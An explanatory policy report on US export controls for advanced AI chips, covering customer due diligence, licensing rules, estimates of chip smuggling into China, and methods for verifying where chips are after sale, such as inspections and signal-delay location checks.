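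A shell company, which has no real business and exists to hold assets or hide an owner, makes the records that the test depends on unreliable. The Malaysian buyer's registered owner might be a local accountant who takes instructions from Beijing. On paper the company has no Chinese parent, and tracing its ownership leads only to the accountant. Looking for the people behind the company helps a little. The cloud proposal defined a beneficial owner as someone who holds at least 25% of a customer or exercises substantial control over it. If five partners hold 20% each, they all fall below that threshold, and the provider has to judge who actually controls the company.

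Screeners therefore look for signs that a company is a shell. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tells sellers to check whether a new customer was incorporated after October 2022, when the chip controls began. It also warns about customers that have almost no online presence, or whose address belongs to a law office or closely resembles that of a listed party. Many honest start-ups are new and work from a rented office, so these signs produce false alarms. Avellar and Grunewald recommend specialised software that searches company filings for hidden links. They rate such enhanced checks as only moderately effective, and note that a check before export cannot monitor what happens afterwards.

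End use is the hardest of the three facts to establish. Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. Yet the November 2026 BIS rule depends partly on end use, because it exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. A large Chinese shopping company has a real need for such systems, but a data centre that relies on the exemption has to establish that the company is using the rented chips for recommendations and not to train a general model.

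### What counts as knowing

Checks rarely give certainty, so the duty needs a standard for how much a firm must know before the law holds it responsible. Many of the EAR's rules on end use and end users depend on "knowledge", which has a broader meaning there than in everyday speech. The law firm MassPoint quotes the definition as including "awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded the facts or wilfully avoided them.

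*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains how a company should behave under this standard. Suppose a server maker gets an order for 500 AI servers from a company that has done little business before, offers to pay cash and does not want the usual installation service. Each of these is a red flag on BIS's list. The server maker then has a duty to inquire about the end use, the end user and the destination. It may go ahead if the answers explain the red flags. Otherwise, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application, and wait. If it ships anyway, it risks a finding that it had knowledge.

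BIS tells exporters that they have no general duty to "go behind" what a customer says unless a red flag or an express rule requires it. On its own, this would reward companies for learning as little as possible, so BIS also forbids "self-blinding". A company must not cut off information that would reach it in the normal course of business, for example by telling its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning where the goods are going. BIS would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge, even if the employee never told the compliance department.

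The ban stops a company from blocking information, but it doesn't cover a company that never collected much in the first place. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 chip guidance addresses this by treating missing information as a red flag. A seller has a red flag to resolve if it cannot work out where a customer's ultimate parent is, and so does a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China. A seller that doesn't know these facts can no longer go ahead with the sale and has to ask.

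The agency can also supply the knowledge itself. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes how BIS, in guidance on Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend, told industry that it believed their design and production probably broke US rules. After that, a buyer could hardly claim ignorance. According to the law firm Davis Polk, BIS interpreted the knowledge standard in separate guidance for banks as an affirmative duty to investigate and screen. That is hard to reconcile with telling exporters that they need not inquire unless something looks wrong. One advantage of the standard is that BIS can broaden it without rewriting the law, though companies reasonably complain about this flexibility.

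### Strict liability and checklists

Under strict liability, a firm is responsible for a forbidden sale regardless of what it knew, so the government doesn't have to prove the firm's state of mind. The firm also has a strong reason to find out more. US export control already works this way in part. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties for unlicensed exports without showing that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules.

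Strict liability suits facts that a careful seller can find out, such as a chip's TPP or the country on the delivery label, but it works badly for hidden facts. If a cloud provider is liable for a secret owner it could not have discovered, it will turn away anyone who looks foreign or unfamiliar, including an honest start-up in Kuala Lumpur. It is probably sensible to apply strict liability to the item and the destination, and a knowledge standard to concealed ownership and purpose.

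With a fixed checklist, a firm knows it has done its duty once it has collected the listed documents and consulted the listed databases. Small companies can afford this, and an inspector can verify it in an afternoon. Industry often wants something similar, and BIS wrote its January 2025 due-diligence rule for chip factories in response to public requests for additional procedures. But it is less certain that a checklist will catch smugglers, who can read it too and prepare the right papers. A firm that has completed every item also has no reason to mention that the customer sounded odd on the phone.

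Checklists also go out of date. BIS's general list of red flags had grown to 29 by the end of September 2025, but the agency soon suspended the newest one along with the Affiliates Rule. Another red flag concerned cloud customers who train models covered by an export classification that BIS abolished in November 2026. BIS calls the list illustrative, so an exporter can't treat it as complete, and the agency can add to it as smugglers change their methods.

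The rule for chip factories combines a checklist with a presumption. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips, even if they have no suspicions about the customer. Unless someone can show that a chip is harmless, it is treated as controlled, so BIS does not have to prove what the factory knew. One way to avoid the presumption is to deal with a designer that BIS has approved or one that is "authorized". Since April 2026, authorized status lasts only 180 days after the designer applies for approval and comes with quarterly reporting. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the exceptions for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

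### Refusing, reporting or asking permission

When a customer fails the check, the duty can require the firm to refuse the transaction, report it or seek a licence for it. Refusal is fast, but it leaves a private company to judge the case, and the customer may try another supplier. Reporting informs the government and lets the transaction continue in the meantime. A licence requirement stops the transaction while officials decide, which makes sense when they have intelligence that the firm lacks.

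Under the cloud proposal, a provider that could not verify a customer would follow its own written procedures on when to refuse the account, restrict it, watch it more closely or close it. The procedures would also have to cover redress for these customers. If a foreign customer planned a large training run, the provider could let it continue and would only have to report it within 15 days. The report would give the estimated number of operations, the planned dates, the type of chip and the security around the finished model. The department could separately order providers to bar a particular foreign person or country, but it would have to give them 180 days to comply.

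BIS chose licensing with case-by-case review in its November 2026 rule. Licensing works only if the office that reads the applications can keep up. In the illustrative example, universal screening produced 10,089 flags. If each became a licence application, officials would read about 112 applications for every prohibited customer they found. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as underfunded and hampered by outdated technology. Licensing therefore suits a narrow trigger better than a wide one, which would fit better with reports that software can sort.

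### Records and protection for careful firms

Records let an inspector see later whether a firm did its checks. Under the cloud proposal, a provider would keep the identifying information, a copy or description of each document it relied on, and a note of how it resolved any substantive discrepancy. The note is the most useful of these because it shows whether anyone thought about the answers. The provider would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used, while the EAR's general retention period is five years. Long retention helps with slow investigations but creates a store of identity documents that thieves could target, so the department wanted encryption and access limited to staff who need it.

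A firm that faces the same penalty whether or not it tried to screen well has less reason to look closely, especially since looking may turn up a red flag that it must then resolve. A safe harbour addresses this problem by protecting a firm from liability if it took specified steps. In 2004 the Department of Commerce proposed one for exporters that incorporated the red flags. The proposal would also have deleted a sentence stating that the KYC guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". That sentence remains, so an exporter who follows the guidance has a good argument but no guaranteed defence.

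The 2024 cloud proposal would have rewarded providers with strong programmes against abuse by letting them apply for an exemption from the customer-identification rules, though not from reporting large training runs. The department would consider whether a provider cooperated with investigators and shared information about threats with other providers. It could withdraw the exemption at any time. Large providers with existing security teams would have found the exemption easiest to obtain, which is a drawback in a market that three companies already dominate.

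Asking the government in advance gives a supplier firmer protection, at least on a narrow question. If a bridge or tunnel connects a chip factory to an advanced one, BIS treats both as part of the same facility, because equipment could easily move between them. A supplier can overcome the red flag raised by this connection if BIS has issued an advisory opinion that the factory's production is not advanced. These opinions take officials' time, so they are better suited to a few factories than to large numbers of cloud accounts.

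A safe harbour should still exclude firms that actually knew the truth, or a smuggler's accomplice could escape liability by keeping complete screening records. It should also continue to protect firms if the agency later changes its interpretation of the rules. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data-centre projects that Chinese-headquartered companies used remotely. Some operators may have screened those customers carefully under the rules as they understood them, and now can't be sure that the screening will protect them.

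## Screening chip buyers before the sale

Sellers of advanced AI chips have been legally required to screen buyers since 2022, which makes them the best example of mandatory screening in practice. A chip may change hands four or five times between its designer and the data centre that runs it. US export law can apply at each handover, but the companies involved differ in what they know about the final user and how easily US courts can reach them.

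### Who checks at each handover

Suppose a data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur wants 64 servers, each with eight Nvidia chips. A very large customer could buy directly from Nvidia. Others go to a server maker such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and many buy through resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply the resellers and rarely deal with end users. The resellers are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world.

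The 512 chips in this order might therefore pass from Nvidia to the server maker, then to a distributor, a reseller and finally the company in Kuala Lumpur. Each seller has to work out what the item is, where it is going and who ultimately owns the buyer. Nvidia can do this easily for a server maker it has supplied for years, but it may never hear of the company in Kuala Lumpur. Only the reseller, probably the smallest firm in the chain, deals with the end user. The EAR cover resale between foreign countries, so they apply to that last sale even if no American company is involved. If the Kuala Lumpur company later sells the servers to a neighbour, it has to do the same checks.

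Liability passes down the supply chain with the chips, a principle US agencies sum up as "the law follows the goods" (quoted in Avellar and Grunewald). Only the reseller is liable for the sale to the Kuala Lumpur company, unless a supplier further up knew of a planned diversion. BIS can fine a foreign reseller from Washington, but to prove the case it may need to see the reseller's records or visit its warehouse, which can be impractical without the local government's help. Chinese law does not deter sellers in China either. *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling, notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal there.

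In all the known cases of diversion that Epoch AI examined, the chips went through middlemen. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that each transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling. Sellers' employees may also take part. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors accuse Super Micro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. If the charges are true, the seller's own staff defeated the screening, and a better customer questionnaire would not have stopped them.

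### Licences by destination and by owner

An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to Macau, to any country in US country groups D:1 (national-security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) or D:5 (arms embargoes) and, since 19 November 2026, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It also needs a licence to send them anywhere outside the United States if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

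The table applies these rules to the same order from six different buyers.

| Buyer | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company in Beijing | Yes | Destination and owner |
| German subsidiary of a Beijing company | Yes | Owner |
| German company with German owners | No | Neither test applies |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company | Yes | Owner and, since November 2026, destination |
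| Malaysian company with Malaysian owners | Yes, since November 2026 | Destination |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a US company | No, if the seller reports the sale | Exclusion for US-headquartered buyers |

Even the German company could need a licence under the separate rule on data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese-owned customers.

BIS can also approve a sale that requires a licence. Since January 2026, it has decided applications for certain chips bound for China case by case, under conditions published in the Federal Register. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The applicant also has to show that the Chinese order will not use factory capacity needed for US customers. Both conditions protect American supply, but neither helps BIS predict what a particular Chinese buyer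 will do with the chips, so buyers have to be screened separately.

### Whether foreign subsidiaries were already covered

The ownership test dates from November 2023, but for about a year companies could not be sure that it still covered the most powerful chips. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for those chips into the section of the EAR that contained the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce that rule, exporters had to guess whether it had also suspended the ownership test. If it had, a Beijing company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

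On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later, BIS responded with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS maintained that the ownership test had applied all along. The test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and the agency had only promised not to enforce that rule's new requirements. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that administration officials spent the following week disputing whether their policy had opened a gap. Tech Times says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but the guidance came only a little over 12 months after the May 2025 announcement.

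BIS has the better legal argument, because a promise not to enforce a rule does not repeal it. But exporters have a fair complaint, because the agency had publicly set aside the rule that contained the test and took a year to explain that it had meant to set aside only part of it. The guidance also allowed bona fide data-centre operators to keep using, storing and servicing chips they already had, "until further notice". BIS probably would not have added this if it believed that no such chips had reached Chinese-owned companies.

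Nobody has published a reliable count of those chips. Tom's Hardware repeats a guess of "hundreds of thousands" from one *South China Morning Post* source, but its headline applies the number to chips and its text applies it to servers, which usually hold several chips each. Sellers who supplied the subsidiaries may now face penalties. Tech Times writes that these could cover sales as far back as November 2023. BIS's guidance directs companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing their own violations.

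### The five-country requirement

The November 2026 rule addresses a different weakness. A seller may apply the ownership test honestly and still get the wrong answer. BIS chose the five countries because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Previously, a seller could ship to a Malaysian company that appeared to have Malaysian owners. Now the seller has to apply for a licence, and US officials who may have intelligence about the buyer make the decision. They are more likely than a reseller to detect a shell company that has a local accountant as its registered owner.

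The licence requirement makes every honest buyer in those countries wait, and it adds work for BIS, which already has too much. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still leave it short of resources. The exclusion for US-headquartered buyers reduces the work. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers sales in which the final recipient or end user is a qualifying company with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent, and the seller has to report those sales. American cloud companies can therefore keep equipping data centres in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. To use the exclusion, a seller must first establish that the buyer is American, which takes the same ownership research that the licence was supposed to back up.

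Smugglers may move to a sixth country, so the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. These threats give a government such as Malaysia's a reason to investigate resellers whom BIS cannot reach.

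AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported the day after the announcement that Singapore's digital and trade ministries said they were studying the details. The rule took effect immediately, with 30 days' grace for qualifying shipments already on their way, but BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it.

### Chips made for an unapproved designer

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips might try to have its own chips made abroad by ordering them through a design company in a third country. The contract factory that receives the order, such as TSMC or Samsung, then has to decide whether the design is for a controlled AI chip.

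Factories used to rely mainly on what the designer told them, plus a red flag for chips with more than 50 billion transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) and high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory used in AI chips. In its January 2025 rule for chip factories, BIS explained why this was not enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceed the performance limit. A designer can misstate what a chip does, and its contract may forbid the factory from examining the design file. Even with the file, the factory may find it hard to judge the chip's performance. If another company packages the bare pieces of silicon into a finished chip, the factory may never see the final product.

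BIS therefore introduced the presumption that logic chips made with advanced processes are controlled data-centre chips. At first, a factory or packaging company that could not overcome it needed a licence to ship the chips anywhere in the world. The November 2026 rule abolished that worldwide requirement, so the need for a licence now depends on the same tests of destination and ownership as for other AI chips. The January 2025 rule gave factories and packagers three ways to overcome the presumption:

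- The designer is on BIS's approved list or has "authorized" status. An authorised designer fills in a form about its end users, which the factory passes to BIS, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.
- The factory packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and verifies the number of transistors. Part of what it must attest is that the finished chip either has fewer than 30 billion transistors or contains no high-bandwidth memory.
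- A packaging company on BIS's approved list verifies the number of transistors. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) points out that no similar list exists for factories.

BIS chose these measures because companies can verify them. A factory knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the packager. Neither company has to trust the designer's description of what the chip is for.

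Authorised status was meant to be temporary, covering designers until they joined the approved list. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have kept it for only 180 days after applying for approval. A few days before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. BIS expected the delay to result in about 20 more approved designers.

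The November 2026 rule narrowed the other two routes for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. According to Morrison Foerster, whether a route is still open depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The change is aimed at designers in places where AI chips need a licence, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, describes a sharp cut in the route through approved packagers, with the stated purpose of stopping Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. It also describes concern about lost business at Samsung's contract chipmaking arm and at Korean packaging companies.

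Affected designers can no longer rely as easily on a transistor count to show that a chip doesn't need a licence. They will more often have to get approval themselves, or their factory will need a licence wherever the destination or the owner requires one. This should hinder front companies whose chips look harmless, but a real start-up in Singapore may face the same delay even if its chip has nothing to do with AI.

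### What a seller can find out about a buyer

Exporters ordinarily check customers mostly by collecting their name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. Some also consult the local business register. Avellar and Grunewald propose a more thorough procedure for cases that BIS defines as high-risk. They think exporters could begin using it within about a year.

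The seller would first ask the customer for documents showing its registration number, its parents and subsidiaries, each shareholder's percentage stake, and the names of its directors and top executives. It would also ask what the chips are for and where they will be installed, and request a signed statement that they will not be used for military purposes or weapons of mass destruction.

The next step is to compare those names with government lists. Avellar and Grunewald name five: the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists, the Denied Persons List of people who have lost their export privileges, the Unverified List of parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm, and the Military End-User List. A listed company that orders under its own name will fail this check, but most smugglers avoid doing that.

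Ownership research uses software to look for what the customer left off the form, such as a parent company. The software can miss a complicated corporate structure if its database is incomplete or outdated. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS may eventually have to accredit ownership research services. At the end of the procedure, the seller would file a form with BIS to confirm that it had screened the customer against the lists, verified the customer's owners and resolved any red flags.

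Documents, lists and ownership research receive a single combined effectiveness rating of "medium", meaning they provide meaningful assurance but a sophisticated buyer can get around them. Ownership research probably provides most of that assurance, because it is the only part that goes beyond what the customer chose to submit.

A line-of-business check compares a customer's declared purpose with the business shown in its company records. A small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips would stand out. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check "low" because a moderately well-resourced adversary acting alone can defeat it with a front company in a suitable industry. They recommend it for countries where the risk of diversion is not high, or as one check among several. They would leave it to accredited auditors with local knowledge, since official records can be hard to obtain and customers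 can falsify the copies they submit.

These ratings are expert judgements. Avellar and Grunewald considered how well each check would work against state-linked buyers, companies that use shell firms, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers, but they did not test any of them. All the methods they rate "high" involve finding out where the chips are after the sale.

### How many chips reach China anyway

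Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is similar, at about 466,000, and it gives a 90% probability that the true number is between 211,000 and 1.09 million.

A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate seller and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total once from the sellers' side and once from the buyers'. For the first estimate, it collected indictments and press investigations that together allege that about 157,000 chips were diverted. More than four-fifths of these come from two cases, the Super Micro case and that of a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres appeared to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported. The missing chips may have an innocent explanation, and the model allows for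 the possibility that none of them went to China.

Epoch AI then reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, and increased it to account for undiscovered smuggling. The second adjustment matters more. Epoch AI's central assumption is that a quarter of smuggling is discovered, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion, but it allows for rates from 10% to 80%. If 100,000 chips are known to have been smuggled, the true total is 125,000 at a discovery rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25% and a million at 10%.

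The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, based on journalists' counts, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

Epoch AI compared the two results in H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. A weighted blend gave 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The blended estimate is higher than the number of smuggled chips because many of them were newer and faster than the H100. Blending also narrowed the range, which is justified only to the extent that the two methods make independent errors. Both methods use some of the same cases, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

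The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier modelled smuggling in 2024 alone by extrapolating from known cases. CNAS (2025) arrived at a median of around 140,000 chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended that estimate to 2025. Epoch AI's comparison gives these medians, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
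| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

The medians are close, but the three estimates are not independent, which weakens the confirmation. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed the dealer method and several of its assumptions from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical dealer sells, the error affects all three estimates.

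Customs records offer a more independent check on the smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price in the Super Micro case, about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. Two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as when goods travel through a third port, so the gap supports the estimates but doesn't prove them.

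All these estimates stop at the end of 2025, before the five-country requirement, so they cannot show whether it works. They also leave out chips that Chinese companies' subsidiaries bought and kept in other countries.

Epoch AI measures the smuggled share in computing power rather than chips sold. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The smuggled share of Nvidia's own output must be higher, because the world total includes chips by Google and others, while the known smuggling cases involve Nvidia's. The share of China's total matters more for a policy meant to limit the compute available there. Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total at Epoch AI's median and more than half at the top of its range.

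## Verifying where chips are after the sale

Smugglers supplied perhaps a third of China's AI compute while sellers were already required to screen their buyers. A check at the sale can establish who the buyer is and where the chips are meant to go, but not whether the buyer will still have them a month later. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. A drug company has plausible uses for AI chips, so a seller could have checked its name, owners and line of business and found nothing wrong.

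Ansari points out that US chip controls assume somebody can verify the end user after the sale, but provide no way to do so. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place.

### Shipping documents and inventory software

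The least intrusive method is to pick a random sample of chips and follow their paperwork. In the process Avellar and Grunewald describe, an auditor first compares the licence, purchase order and invoice with the export filing to see whether the parties, quantities and destinations agree. The auditor then checks these documents against the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving log. If the licence names Kuala Lumpur and the waybill shows a delivery to Hong Kong, investigators have a lead.

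Language models could read many of these documents, but smugglers can forge them, and Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "low". They think its most practical use is to confirm that US companies are not selling directly to forbidden customers. Even complete and accurate documents only track the chips until they are delivered to the buyer.

US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some AI chip shipments that they thought smugglers were likely to divert, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can expose a diversion in transit, but it stops being useful once somebody finds it or unpacks the server.

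Inventory software runs in the data centre and reports which chips are installed there. Nvidia now requires cloud firms outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). This is company policy, so Nvidia could relax it. The software also runs on machines the customer controls, so a dishonest customer has a chance to alter the reports.

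### Video inspections and return requests

An inspector can view the chips remotely, either through fixed cameras, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to monitor nuclear material, or through a camera that an employee carries around the data centre. In the second case, the inspector directs the employee, perhaps asking them to open a particular rack or hold up a code the inspector has just supplied.

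The unexpected instructions guard against software that can now generate a convincing live video of a data centre that doesn't exist. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest cameras that carry a cryptographic certificate, and placing each fixed camera in view of another so that tampering with one shows up on the other. They still rate both versions only "medium".

Under a return request, the owner would send the chip in for inspection. BIS would keep a registry of serial numbers, choose some at random, and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

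The number of requests determines how much this can detect. If a buyer has diverted a fraction q of its chips, the chance that n random requests include at least one diverted chip is approximately

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose a company has 2,000 chips on its books but has sold half of them to China. If BIS asks about five chips at random, it has a 97% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the company has sold only 5% of the chips, that chance falls to 23%, and BIS would need to ask about 59 chips to raise it to 95%.

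Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on owners would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips with a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, or nine chips in a fleet of 2,000. But for that fleet, 59 requests would be more than six times as many. The argument is stronger for an operator with 100,000 chips, which would already replace about 450 a year.

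A smuggler might also fly the requested chip back from China in time. Requiring an established courier makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, since the smuggler could hand the chip to the courier after the flight. The smuggler could also send a different chip with the right serial number attached, so embassy staff would need training and secure storage.

### On-site inspections and the Super Micro case

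In an on-site inspection, BIS or an auditor visits the data centre, counts the chips and compares a random sample of serial numbers with the records. The inspectors photograph what they find and report any discrepancies. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these inspections as "high", but would reserve them for high-risk exports because they are expensive and intrusive.

The inspectors also need to know which chips should be at a site. BIS's export records show the total shipped to a customer over time, not what the customer holds today. Foreign data centres approved under BIS's Validated End User programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules do not require other buyers to keep such logs.

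The 2026 Super Micro indictment describes how an inspection can fail even when the records are good. In Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the allegations against three men affiliated with the company, non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers replaced servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. If the allegations are true, an inspector who checked only the stickers would have counted every server as present.

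Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone who meets them against a list submitted beforehand, test whether the equipment works, and examine the labels for tampering. Switching on a chip and verifying its identity cryptographically is a stronger test but takes longer, so they suggest reading serial numbers first and using the cryptographic test as confirmation.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

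The delay check needs no visitor and no camera. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a short message to the chip and times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so the greatest possible distance is

distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2).

A reply after 8 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 800 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that area includes Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. It excludes China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds.

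Cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. A smuggler can also add delay deliberately, but that only makes the chip look farther away. If an honest operator's network is slow and the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit becomes 3,000 km and the circle includes Shenzhen. The check then can't rule out that the chip is in China, but it doesn't show that the chip is there. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, because a signal can't travel faster than the fibre allows.

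Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could also make a chip appear closer by using private high-speed lines. How much this helps depends on how the server converts time into distance. If it assumes the delays of ordinary internet traffic, it gets a smaller circle, but a chip outside the circle could appear to be inside it if the smuggler has an unusually direct cable. Using the physical speed limit prevents this but makes the circle larger, and that limit has to allow for links faster than ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so the 8-millisecond reply could come from up to 1,200 km away, still well short of China.

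The method is weakest near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there could show that a chip is outside China only if the chip's reply arrived within about 1.5 milliseconds. A regulator would need many landmark servers near borders, and would have to protect them, because anyone who takes over a server can falsify its measurements.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours signal delay over satellite positioning because signal delay is harder to fake. It is much less precise, but enforcing export controls usually requires knowing only which country a chip is in.

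### How the chip proves its identity

Timing alone would show only that some computer replied, and a smuggler could leave a cheap machine in Kuala Lumpur to answer for chips in Shenzhen. The landmark server therefore sends an unpredictable number, which the chip signs with a secret key that no other chip has. The server verifies the signature and stops the clock. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and forwarding the number to Shenzhen would add the travel time that the test is designed to detect. Every millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 km to the radius, so the signing time has to be short or predictable.

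All of this depends on the key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access, which a smuggler would have, might extract it. The machine in Kuala Lumpur could then answer correctly with a copied key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and in small-scale tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. Those tests don't show whether the method would work across hundreds of thousands of chips.

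Leading AI chips already contain unique keys. Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary version of the delay check for Nvidia's H100, and that Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips. They cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. At about $31,000 per chip, the price in the Super Micro case, $12.5 million would buy about 400 chips.

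The check only works once a chip is installed and connected. A chip that disappears from a warehouse can't respond to a landmark server, and a smuggler can keep it offline afterwards. A long period without a response therefore has to count as a reason to investigate, even though many unresponsive chips will be in storage or broken.

### Which methods hold up

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared these methods in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise says a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and the delay check met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

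| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Meets CSET's four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Low | Not in the comparison |
| Inventory software | Not rated | No |
| Video inspection | Medium | No |
| Return request | High | No |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes |
| Satellite positioning | Not rated | No |
| Signal delay | High | Yes |

The two studies disagree about return requests. CSET's stricter judgment seems right if embassy staff only read serial numbers, since Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn about swapped labels and replicas. Staff who could power up the chip and test its key would be much harder to fool.

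CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two qualifying methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the delay check in any scenario. One likely reason is that inspection costs rise with every visit, while a landmark server can test chips at many sites. If a visit cost $25,000, then $12.5 million, the upper estimate for a year of landmark servers, would pay for 500 visits.

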